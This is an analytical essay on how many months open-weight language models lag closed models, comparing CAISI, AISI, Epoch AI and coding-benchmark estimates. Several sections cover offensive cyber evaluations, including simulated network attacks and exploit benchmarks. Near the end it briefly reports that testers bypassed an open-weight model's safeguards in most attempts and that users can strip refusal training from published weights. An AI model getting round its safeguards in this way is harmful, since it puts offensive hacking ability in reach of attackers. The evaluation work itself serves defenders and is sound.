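The sharpest criticism of the V4 Pro result came from the newsletter Interconnects. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that three benchmarks, PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, produce most of the difference. They have reservations about each:

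- CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest.
- PortBench is private to CAISI.
- CAISI scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

They are right that CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench have a large influence on the estimate. The first two were the only tests V4 Pro took in their domains. If CAISI's weights cover only the tests a model took, the three carry half the total weight. Their effect on the estimate is even larger than that, because a maths test on which every model scores above 90% does little to show which model is better.

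Comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5 supports the same point. CAISI had given four of the public tests to GPT-5 in 2025, and V4 Pro beat it on all four, by 3 to 11 points. CAISI may have changed its settings in between, but if the scores are comparable, V4 Pro's results on other tests must have lowered its overall performance to GPT-5's level.

The objection to CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scoring is weaker. A reader of the 17-benchmark study noted that CAISI's scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are both about six points below the official ones. If V4 Pro's score is low by a similar amount, the gap between the models is unchanged. ARC-AGI-2 also puts V4 Pro less than eight months behind when the lag is measured by date. In the same exchange, the WeirdML team agreed that an official score of 40% would match closed models from November 2025, five months before V4 Pro. Lower thresholds that V4 Pro crossed at the same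 time would have lags of eight or nine months.

Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI runs models in a basic agent loop with a fixed token budget, although developers train them to work in products such as Claude Code. They cite Bun, a JavaScript tool whose port from Zig to Rust involved a million lines of changes, as evidence that such setups understate what models can do. This is a fair criticism of PortBench as a measure of absolute ability, but a better scaffold would shorten the lag only if it helped open-weight models more than closed ones, and the scaffold comparisons of 2026 don't consistently show that. CAISI didn't address any of these objections in its July report, where it used the same agent and token budgets and still listed V4 Pro's cyber score as an estimate.

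Of the two critics, Florian Brand, who wrote most of the passage, thinks the best open-weight models are close to closed ones in real performance, while Nathan Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead. As an alternative to CAISI's figure, they point to Epoch AI's index, where the gap has been three to seven months since R1's release.

### Tuning, subject matter or missing models

**Tuning to public tests.** A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark by training it on leaked answers or on tasks that imitate the benchmark, or by adjusting it until its score rises. Cloutier and colleagues think it is easy to raise scores on public benchmarks by building training tasks that closely mimic them. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to be seen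 as right behind the best closed models. Lambert does not accept that this alone explains their standing, and calls the models strong.

V4 Pro lags by two months on the tests DeepSeek chose and by eight months on CAISI's, which fits this explanation. It also fits the simpler explanation that DeepSeek reported the tests on which its model did best. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did worst.

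If tuning had inflated V4 Pro's SWE-bench score, a closed model with a similar score should do clearly better on PortBench, which is unpublished. GPT-5.4 mini scores one point lower than V4 Pro on SWE-bench and three points lower on PortBench, so V4 Pro's PortBench score is about what we would expect from its SWE-bench score. GPT-5.4 mini is only one small closed model, and OpenAI may have tuned it for SWE-bench too, but the comparison gives no sign that V4 Pro's SWE-bench score is unusually inflated. METR also found no memorisation in an early check of DeepSeek-V3 that used reworded and unpublished science questions.

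Private benchmarks often cover different subjects from public ones, which may explain some of the larger lag. In the 17-benchmark study, the reasoning category has the largest lag, but all three of its benchmarks are private, so the effect of subject can't be separated from the effect of secrecy. CAISI's results for K2 Thinking show that gaps also vary among public tests, where secrecy can't be the cause. K2 Thinking was half a point behind GPT-5 on the question set MMLU-Pro and slightly ahead on one maths test, but seven points behind on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that contrast arises because scores near 90% have little room to differ. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is also public, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points, a larger gap than on PortBench. Large gaps can therefore occur on public tests, although developers may never have tuned their models for a public test that few people report.

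Lambert describes a market that could produce such differences. Leading American companies pay very high prices for new training environments, and developers close behind them buy the environments later at a steep discount. Open-weight models would then catch up first on established subjects such as coding, and lag longest on new ones such as accounting or law, where less data is public. The Vals AI index, which uses private, expert-built tests in finance, law, tax, healthcare and coding, is evidence against a larger lag on private benchmarks. Kimi K3 ranks third on it, behind only Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, according to Gradient, a company that compares open and closed models.

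A threshold lag can grow considerably when a private leaderboard leaves out a few open-weight models. Suppose closed models cross 20%, 30% and 40% in January, April and July, and three open-weight models each cross one of those thresholds six months later. The average lag is six months. If the leaderboard tests only the last open-weight model, that model crosses all three thresholds at once, with lags of 12, nine and six months. The average rises to nine months, even though the models themselves are the same. That three-month increase is close to the whole difference between the study's public and private estimates.

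The WeirdML team tried to guard against this by rejecting any threshold where an untested model would probably have changed the gap much. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements from what it could find about each benchmark, and the team overruled it only to accept some data points it had rejected. The remaining error could be a month or more, but it can't explain CAISI's eight-month estimate, which came from testing V4 Pro directly.

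Private and public benchmarks also differ in who runs the tests. Owners of private benchmarks often rely on outside hosts to run open-weight models, which can lengthen the measured lag. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private maths test, and developers of closed models receive ARC-AGI questions through their own services during testing. Any advantage this gives closed models would also lengthen the lag. Developers report many public benchmark scores themselves, including every open-weight score that first crossed a threshold on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. If those open-weight scores are too high, the measured lag on public benchmarks is too short.

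CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so faulty outside hosts can't be the sole cause of the larger lags. Its results don't show whether tuning or subject matter is responsible, since porting a program and fixing a bug are different skills. To find out, a tester would need to write new tasks by the same method as SWE-bench, keep them unpublished, and give both sets to the same open-weight and closed models. If the open-weight models trailed by more on the new set, tuning would be the likely cause.

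## Lag on short cyber tasks and long simulated attacks

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for two open-weight models on short hacking tasks and a long simulated attack. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models on the short tasks and nearly seven behind on the long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and at least seven on the long attack. Both models lagged further on the long attack, which is direct but thin evidence that the lag grows with task length.

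### The two tests

Each short task tests a specific security skill. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen of the 70 require a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Every model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

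The long test, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and works through a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score is the average number of steps it completed. The network has no active defenders or defensive software, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alerts.

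| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (level) | 4.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Long attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (level) | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (level) | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Long attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (ahead of V4-Pro) | At least 6.8 |

AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro. V4-Pro performed worse than Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't among the best closed models at hacking when it came out. A stronger closed model may have passed V4-Pro's level earlier, so this comparison gives only a minimum for V4-Pro's lag on the long attack.

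The four-month figure for short tasks has independent support. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, used different benchmarks and also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, whereas AISI used outside hosts, so a faulty host is unlikely to have distorted AISI's result much. GLM-5.2 did score lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult security challenges, solving 39% compared with the 46% CAISI had reported for Opus 4.6. The standard error on GLM-5.2's score is about three points, so chance could explain the difference.

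### Whether longer tasks mean a longer lag

A long chain of steps exaggerates small differences between models. If an agent completes each step with probability *q* and stops at its first failure, the average number of steps it completes out of 32 is

q + q² + q³ + … + q³²

At 92% reliability per step, that comes to about 11 steps. At 96% it is between 17 and 18, and at 99% it is 27. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry them, but the calculation shows why models that look close on short tasks can get very different results on a long attack.

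This widens the score gap without lengthening the lag. Under the formula, a higher *q* always gives a higher score, so the models keep the same order, and a model that matched Opus 4.6 on single steps would also match it on the whole chain. If GLM-5.2 really has a longer lag on the long attack, it must be weaker at something the short tasks barely test.

GLM-5.2 may fall behind on long attacks because it can't keep a plan going for hours, or because it lacks the skill for a particular step late in the chain. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI says these curves can't distinguish a missing cyber skill from a failure to sustain the plan. GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the short tasks, which makes a general lack of skill less likely, but only eight of those tasks were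 at the expert level. A cleaner test would start fresh runs just beyond step 11. If GLM-5.2 could complete the later steps from there, the problem would be sustaining the attack.

The token budget is another possible explanation, since the long attack allowed 40 times as many tokens per run as a short task, and closed models might make better use of them. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon on Lyptus Research's 291 cyber tasks rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget increased from two million tokens to ten million. At the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus found for models since 2024, that increase equals about ten months of progress. But a larger budget left AISI's short-task matches unchanged, so the token budget probably doesn't explain the difference between the two lags.

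The wide spacing of closed releases is a bigger problem. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on the long attack. Those two models came out 73 days apart, which accounts for the entire 2.4-month difference in GLM-5.2's lag. If GLM-5.2 had completed a few more steps of the attack on average, the comparison could have shown little or no difference.

AISI calls the long-task evidence weaker because it has far fewer simulations than short tasks, but its other simulations gave broadly similar results. V4-Pro's result is harder to attribute to a near-tie, since the model matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on the long simulations. In METR's task-level results, Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed tasks beyond a certain length. Together, these results make it more likely than not that the lag grows with task length, perhaps by two months or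 so between AISI's short tasks and its simulations, but two models are too few to establish how fast it grows.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI had promised to test Kimi K3 next. It published preliminary results with CAISI on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI announced the model, and updated them in August. In their tests, K3 completed an average of 17 of the long attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven of ten.

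One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true completion rate from 0.3% to 45%, so the average number of steps completed is the better measure. By that measure, K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 and therefore of Opus 4.5, so its lag on the long attack is below 7.7 months. The two institutes do not give a lag in months.

They also ran K3 on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known software flaws. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the benchmark's highest level, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 therefore trails the best closed models on the long attack partly because its cyber skills are weaker, even if planning also matters.

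GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier tests. It came out almost three months before K3, so K3's lag on ExploitBench is at least that long. Its lag on the other test is less than eight months. These bounds are too loose to determine whether K3's lag grows with task length.

In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of its challenges but solved none in one suite. Irregular judged K3 substantially more reliable over long runs because it kept track of its progress and recovered from failed approaches. This suggests that planning problems contributed to GLM-5.2's stall on AISI's network. On Irregular's harder suite, FrontierCyber, K3 had no verified solutions either.

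Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did better, completing three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones. Counting scenarios solved "at least once" gives a higher score than averaging over all runs, so a lag calculated from it would be too short unless the closed models were scored the same way.

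### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI also publishes a cyber version of its capabilities index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this index, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate:

| Model | Type | Released or announced (2026) | Cyber index |
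|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | By mid-September | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted access | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | By October | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October | 171 |

Closed models passed 160 between March and April, six to seven months before October. That gap runs to the date of Epoch AI's analysis, at least a month after GLM-5.3's release. A look-back lag runs only to the release, which makes it at most five or six months. Barry's figure is therefore compatible with AISI's four to seven months and doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind between July and October.

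The two estimates aren't independent either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the roughly fifteen sets of tests in the June version of the index, including AISI's short tasks and simulated networks. The short tasks count as four benchmarks, one for each difficulty level. Epoch AI read many of AISI's scores off published charts and fitted them together with the other scores, using the same general method as for its main index.

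Most of the tests measure whether a model can exploit a known weakness. Only three of the fifteen sets involve a whole attack, and the results for one of those come from OpenAI's reports on its own models. The cyber index therefore mainly measures shorter work. If open-weight models lag further on long attacks, a combined score would hide much of the difference.

The uncertainty is large even for well-known closed models. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability since early 2025, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval from one to five. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests, and GLM-5.3 is only two points below GPT-5.5.

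### Whether the cyber gap has narrowed

AISI compares its new lag of four to seven months with the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The earlier tests were internal, and AISI doesn't break down their results by model or type of test. On short tasks, the new lags of four and five months are below the earlier range. On the long attack, GLM-5.2's lag of 6.7 months is within that range, and V4-Pro's is at least about seven months.

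The case for a narrower gap is therefore reasonable for short tasks but weak for long ones. It also depends on a few leading models. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, and the closed models they matched dated from November 2025 and February 2026. AISI cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

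Lyptus's estimate is between AISI's figures for short and long tasks. The Decoder reports that Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones. Lyptus also found that time horizons have recently doubled every 5.7 months, so open models have about half the time horizon of the best closed model.

### Equal tokens and equal money

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but the open-weight models' tokens were much cheaper at the developers' advertised prices. Actual costs may differ because AISI ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers.

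| Comparison | Model | One long run of 100 million tokens | Each short task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| First pair | GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Second pair | Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| Second pair | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

One long Opus run costs as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs, but the extra runs help only if some of them get past the step where V4-Pro usually stalls.

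K3's record is different because it finished the long attack once. If its true completion rate is 10%, ten independent runs give a 65% chance of at least one completion, about the same as a single run by the best closed models. Because all ten runs are of the same task, this calculation avoids the usual problem that a success rate can hide a mix of easy and impossible tasks. But the 10% is very uncertain, and the simulation puts no limit on failed attempts. In a defended network, those failures might alert someone.

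### The lag as preparation time

AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before open-weight models offer similar abilities without the same safeguards. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests.

Defenders' head start begins when they get the closed model and ends when anyone can download a comparable one. These dates can differ from the release dates in a benchmark table. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so other defenders had a shorter head start or none. Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July but planned to release the weights by 27 July, which gave defenders up to 11 extra days. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms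 that Moonshot did release the weights.

Mythos Preview is a first test of how long the window lasts. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Anthropic's partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By 29 September, Fasano and colleagues considered similarly capable models to have arrived, and named GLM-5.3. CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, less than five and a half months after the partners received Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

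The comparison comes from employees of Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. It concerns whether GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview can build complete exploits on their own, which both can, not how well they do it. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview in October. The window had closed for defenders worried about any model that could build such exploits, but possibly not for those worried about one that could do it as well as Mythos Preview.

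A past lag is also a poor forecast when a new closed model jumps ahead of the trend. If open-weight models follow the old trend *L* months behind, and the new model is *J* months ahead of it, they should need about *L* + *J* months to match that model. With AISI's four to seven months for *L* and Epoch AI's estimates for *J*, the sum is seven to ten months for GPT-5.5 and 11 to 14 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came within two points of GPT-5.5 in about five months, so the actual times may be shorter.

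By October, the closed models Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored six points above Mythos Preview on the cyber index and 11 above GLM-5.3. Defenders with access to them had begun a new period of preparation before open-weight models had fully caught up with the April generation of closed models.

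## Estimates from the coding and agent indices of 2026

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about two months behind closed models when its weights were released, according to the newest estimate, from December 2026. That estimate covers general ability, and results on individual tests of long software tasks vary far more. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on one test but half the score of an older closed model on another. For several other open-weight models, the lag can't be estimated because the published results don't include an old enough closed model.

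### Lag at release and lag today

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied the look-back rule to Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, counting from the day each model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Score | First closed match | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | 64 days | 93 days |
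| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 175 days | 177 days |

By the same rule, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95.

Both figures for K3.1 Pro are correct. Its lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI published the weights on 4 November and had grown to 93 days by 3 December. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3 started at 95 days in late July and, if no other open-weight model overtook it, had reached 194 days by 3 November, the day before K3.1 Pro came out. On that assumption, the lag averaged a little over four months from 27 July to 3 December, twice the figure on the day of K3.1 Pro's release. A company choosing a model on an ordinary day faces a lag closer to that average.

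Neither count changes when a better closed model appears. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which is 31 points above K3.1 Pro. Closed models had gained at most 45 points in the 177 days since Fable 5 came out, so at that pace a gain of 31 points would take at least four months.

K3's lag would be about 11 days shorter if it were measured from the model's announcement on 16 July instead of from the release of its weights.

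### What the index measures

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate across the company's own evaluations, the same kind of fit that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index. The description doesn't name the tests. The best guide to them is the company's other main index, the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights for the November version, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labels the agentic tests.

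| Test | Work tested | Weight | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects that span several weeks | 15% | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research in a terminal | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Hard command-line tasks | 10% | Yes |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems, with a tool for running code | 10% | Yes |
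| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall | 15% | No |
| HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | No |

Six of the nine tests are agentic, and they carry 70% of the weight. Only FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0, which together carry 25%, are mainly about software. A lag on either index therefore partly reflects performance on long software tasks, but also on factual recall, physics and office work.

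The two indices can disagree even though one company runs the tests for both. scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag on the Intelligence Index, where K3 scored below Fable 5, released 37 days before K3's announcement, and above Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days before. This gives a look-back lag of 1.2 months. On the Progress Index, the lag measured from the same announcement is about 2.8 months, because the first closed model to match K3 was GPT-5.5, released in late April. On Epoch AI's index, for which scaling01 also estimated K3's score, the lag is 4.4 months.

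Estimates for GLM-5.2 vary by a similar amount. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it with GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index, a lag of 3.4 months, whereas Epoch AI's scores give a lag of 6.9 months. The smallest lag yaroslavvb found for any leading open-weight model was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but CAISI put that model eight months behind.

Both Intelligence Index calculations used its summer version. Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests twice in September and again in October, so a lag calculated in June isn't directly comparable with one calculated on the current version. The Progress Index exists to avoid this problem, so its figures are better for comparisons over time.

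### SemiAnalysis's comparison by period

In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues argued against measuring all models on one continuous scale, because each benchmark can distinguish between models only for a time. They divided the history of language models into three periods and chose separate tests for each. They scaled each test's scores so that the period's best result was 100, then averaged the scores across tests with equal weight.

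The tests for the agentic period are Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus (web research), τ³-banking (customer service at a bank) and DeepSWE (long software tasks). Cloutier and colleagues start this period with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 overtook it after 4.8 months, with a score of 56.3. They start the reasoning period with o1-preview, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 caught up with it after 8.5 months. They conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new period.

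The 4.8-month lag is a sound measurement, but the halving from 8.5 months depends on using Opus 4.5 as the closed model for comparison. GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, scored higher on the same tests, but Cloutier and colleagues preferred Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. GLM-5.2 took six months to overtake GPT-5.2, and using that lag instead would make the fall much smaller than half. The halving also depends on the tests used. DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview on METR's agent tasks after only 4.3 months, so open-weight models may have been catching up faster on agentic work than on the reasoning tests all along.

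These delays also differ from look-back lags because they measure how long a particular closed model stayed ahead. An open-weight model that overtakes it may score anywhere between it and the next closed model. K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 but apparently not GPT-5.2, so its look-back lag on this set of tests is about 4.3 months, close to the 5.0 months from Epoch AI's index.

By August, Kimi K3 had a higher composite score than Fable 5, which was five weeks older. The SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's products and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

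### Independent results on individual tests

A composite can hide large differences between its parts. DeepSWE, one of SemiAnalysis's four agentic tests, has 113 tasks that the company Datacurve wrote from scratch for 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, every current model runs in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold and attempts all the tasks four times. Running out of time or context counts as a failure, but an error on the host's side does not.

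In the first results from Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, in May 2026, the closed models GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70%, 56% and 32%. The open-weight models Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 24%, 18% and 8%. Two months later, Kimi K3 scored 67.3% on a revised version of the test in the same scaffold.

The next table applies the look-back rule to DeepSWE and four other tests, all run by someone other than the model's developer. K3's lag is measured from its announcement on 16 July.

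| Test and scaffold | Open-weight model | Closed match | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, mini-SWE-agent | Kimi K2.6, 24% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32% | At least 2.0 |
| DeepSWE, mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 8% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32% | At least 2.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, mini-SWE-agent | Kimi K3, 67.3% | Claude Fable 5, 70% | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, Claude Code | GLM-5.2, 5.1% | Claude Opus 4.8, 21.1% | At least 0.6 |
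| Terminal-Bench 4.0, mini-SWE-agent | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67.2% | None | No closed match |
| sudo L7 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16.7% | Claude Fable 5.1, 32.2% | At least 2.1 |
| Ruby on Rails tasks | Kimi K3, 90% | Claude Fable 5, 90% | 1.2 |

K3's estimated lag of 1.2 months on DeepSWE depends on its lead of a fraction of a point over GPT-5.5. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) reports a June score for GPT-5.5 of 67%, plus or minus six points, so K3's lead is well within the margin of error. If the two models are level, K3's lag is 2.8 months, the same as on the Progress Index.

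Some entries are marked "at least" because testers seldom run old closed models on a new benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored lower on Terminal-Bench 3.0 than all seven closed models the Terminal-Bench team listed. One of them, Opus 4.8, came out 19 days before GLM-5.2, and none is as old as GPT-5.4. Its real lag could be two months or more than a year. GLM-5.3 has the same problem on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Li and colleagues found that it scored 43% in its best scaffold, but they compared it only with Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are too recent to use for estimating its lag.

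For DeepSWE, the pace of the closed models that Datacurve did test gives a rough substitute. If success follows a logistic curve, ability rises in step with the log-odds of success:

log-odds = ln( p ÷ (1 − p) )

In log-odds, GPT-5.4's score of 56% is 0.24 and GPT-5.5's 70% is 0.85, so the closed frontier gained 0.61 in the 49 days between them. K2.6's 24% is −1.15, which is 1.39 below GPT-5.4. At the same pace, closed models would have needed 113 days to gain 1.39. K2.6 came out 46 days after GPT-5.4, so its total lag is about 159 days, or 5.2 months. The same calculation gives 8.8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

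Two closed-model scores are a weak basis for a trend. Based on their margins of error alone, four and five points, the lag could be roughly four to eight months for K2.6 and six and a half to 15 months for V4 Pro. Still, the central estimates are close to Epoch AI's five months for K2.6 and CAISI's eight months for V4 Pro. V4 Pro's 2.2-month lag on the Intelligence Index is much harder to reconcile with its 8% score on DeepSWE.

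### Developers' own figures

Developers' own results usually give shorter lags. Kimi K2.6's scores in the table come from a Kili Technology comparison that reproduces Moonshot AI's figures. The other scores come from *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's technical summary of that model. Moonshot ran K2.6 in Terminus 2 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, and K3 in its own product, Kimi Code, for Terminal-Bench 2.1. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, obtained that model's score using Claude Code.

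| Test | Open-weight model | First closed match in the same table | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Kimi K2.6, 66.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 68.5% | 2.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Kimi K2.6, 58.6% | None (GPT-5.4 is next, 57.7%) | No closed match |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2, 82.7% | GPT-5.5, 83.4% | At least 1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Kimi K3, 88.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% | 0.2 |
| FrontierSWE | Kimi K3, 81.2 | Claude Fable 5, 86.6 | 1.2 |
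| ProgramBench | Kimi K3, 77.8 | None (GPT-5.6 Sol is next, 77.6) | No closed match |
| SWE-Marathon | Kimi K3, 42.0 | None (Claude Opus 4.8 is next, 40.0) | No closed match |

The contrast is sharpest for K2.6, which scored one point above GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, by Moonshot's figures, but 32 points below it on DeepSWE. Tuning to SWE-Bench Pro, the older public test, could explain some of that, and so could DeepSWE's difficulty. DeepSWE solutions need 5.5 times as much code, according to Datacurve. Closed models can drop just as steeply. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE.

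Developers don't always report figures that favor their own models. Moonshot reported 67.5% for K3 on DeepSWE in Kimi Code, practically the same as the official 67.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it reported 88.0% for Fable 5, while the benchmark's leaderboard listed 83.1% for that model in Claude Code. Moonshot used the best score across scaffolds for the models it compared with K3, so the comparison wasn't biased against them.

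Terminal-Bench 2.1 is now too easy to measure the lag well. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* lists Fable 5.1 at 91.4%. When the leading models are within a point of one another, results on one or two of the 89 tasks can change the estimated lag from a week to several months.

### Whether the hardest tests show a longer lag

Harder tests spread the scores out. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by five points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by nearly 13 on version 3.0. Some of that increase is only because scores are compressed near the top of the scale.

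Comparing odds of success removes most of that effect. In Moonshot's table, the odds of success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were 15% higher for Opus 4.8 than for GLM-5.2. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, they were five times as high. If the two tests differed only in difficulty, and success fell equally steeply on both, the ratio would have stayed about the same. Either GLM-5.2 was much weaker on the harder tasks than its 2.1 score suggested, or that score, which came from Z.ai itself, was too high. In both cases, the 2.1 score understated the model's gap with Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 also stalled at step 11 of AISI's long simulated attack, which is consistent with a weakness on hard or long tasks.

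The same family of models did well on short tasks. Ruby on Rails (2026), the site of a web framework, published results in August for 21 coding tasks, each run three times. GLM-5.3 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three months old, each passed 79% of the runs. Kimi K3 passed 90%, one run behind the leader. Tasks like these take an agent minutes. Fable 5.1's median run took 5.4 minutes when Kryukov and Petrov (2026) added it to the ranking.

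The evidence on Kimi K3 is mixed. On DeepSWE, it came within six points of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best closed model on that test. Moonshot reported a two-point lead for K3 on SWE-Marathon, but that test has only 20 tasks, so the lead is equivalent to less than half a task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3 scored at most 29% in Li and colleagues' tests, about half of GPT-6 Astra's 60%. The Terminal-Bench team found that leading models rarely reach the eight-hour limit, so the limit is unlikely to explain K3's lower score.

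Moonshot's K3.1 Pro ranked first in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, succeeding in 67.2% of attempts, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%). Each model attempted 66 tasks three times, so K3.1 Pro's lead over Gemini is four successes out of 198 attempts. That lead is too small to prove that K3.1 Pro is better, but the result rules out a lag of many months on these tasks. The tasks are public, so Moonshot could have tuned the model for them.

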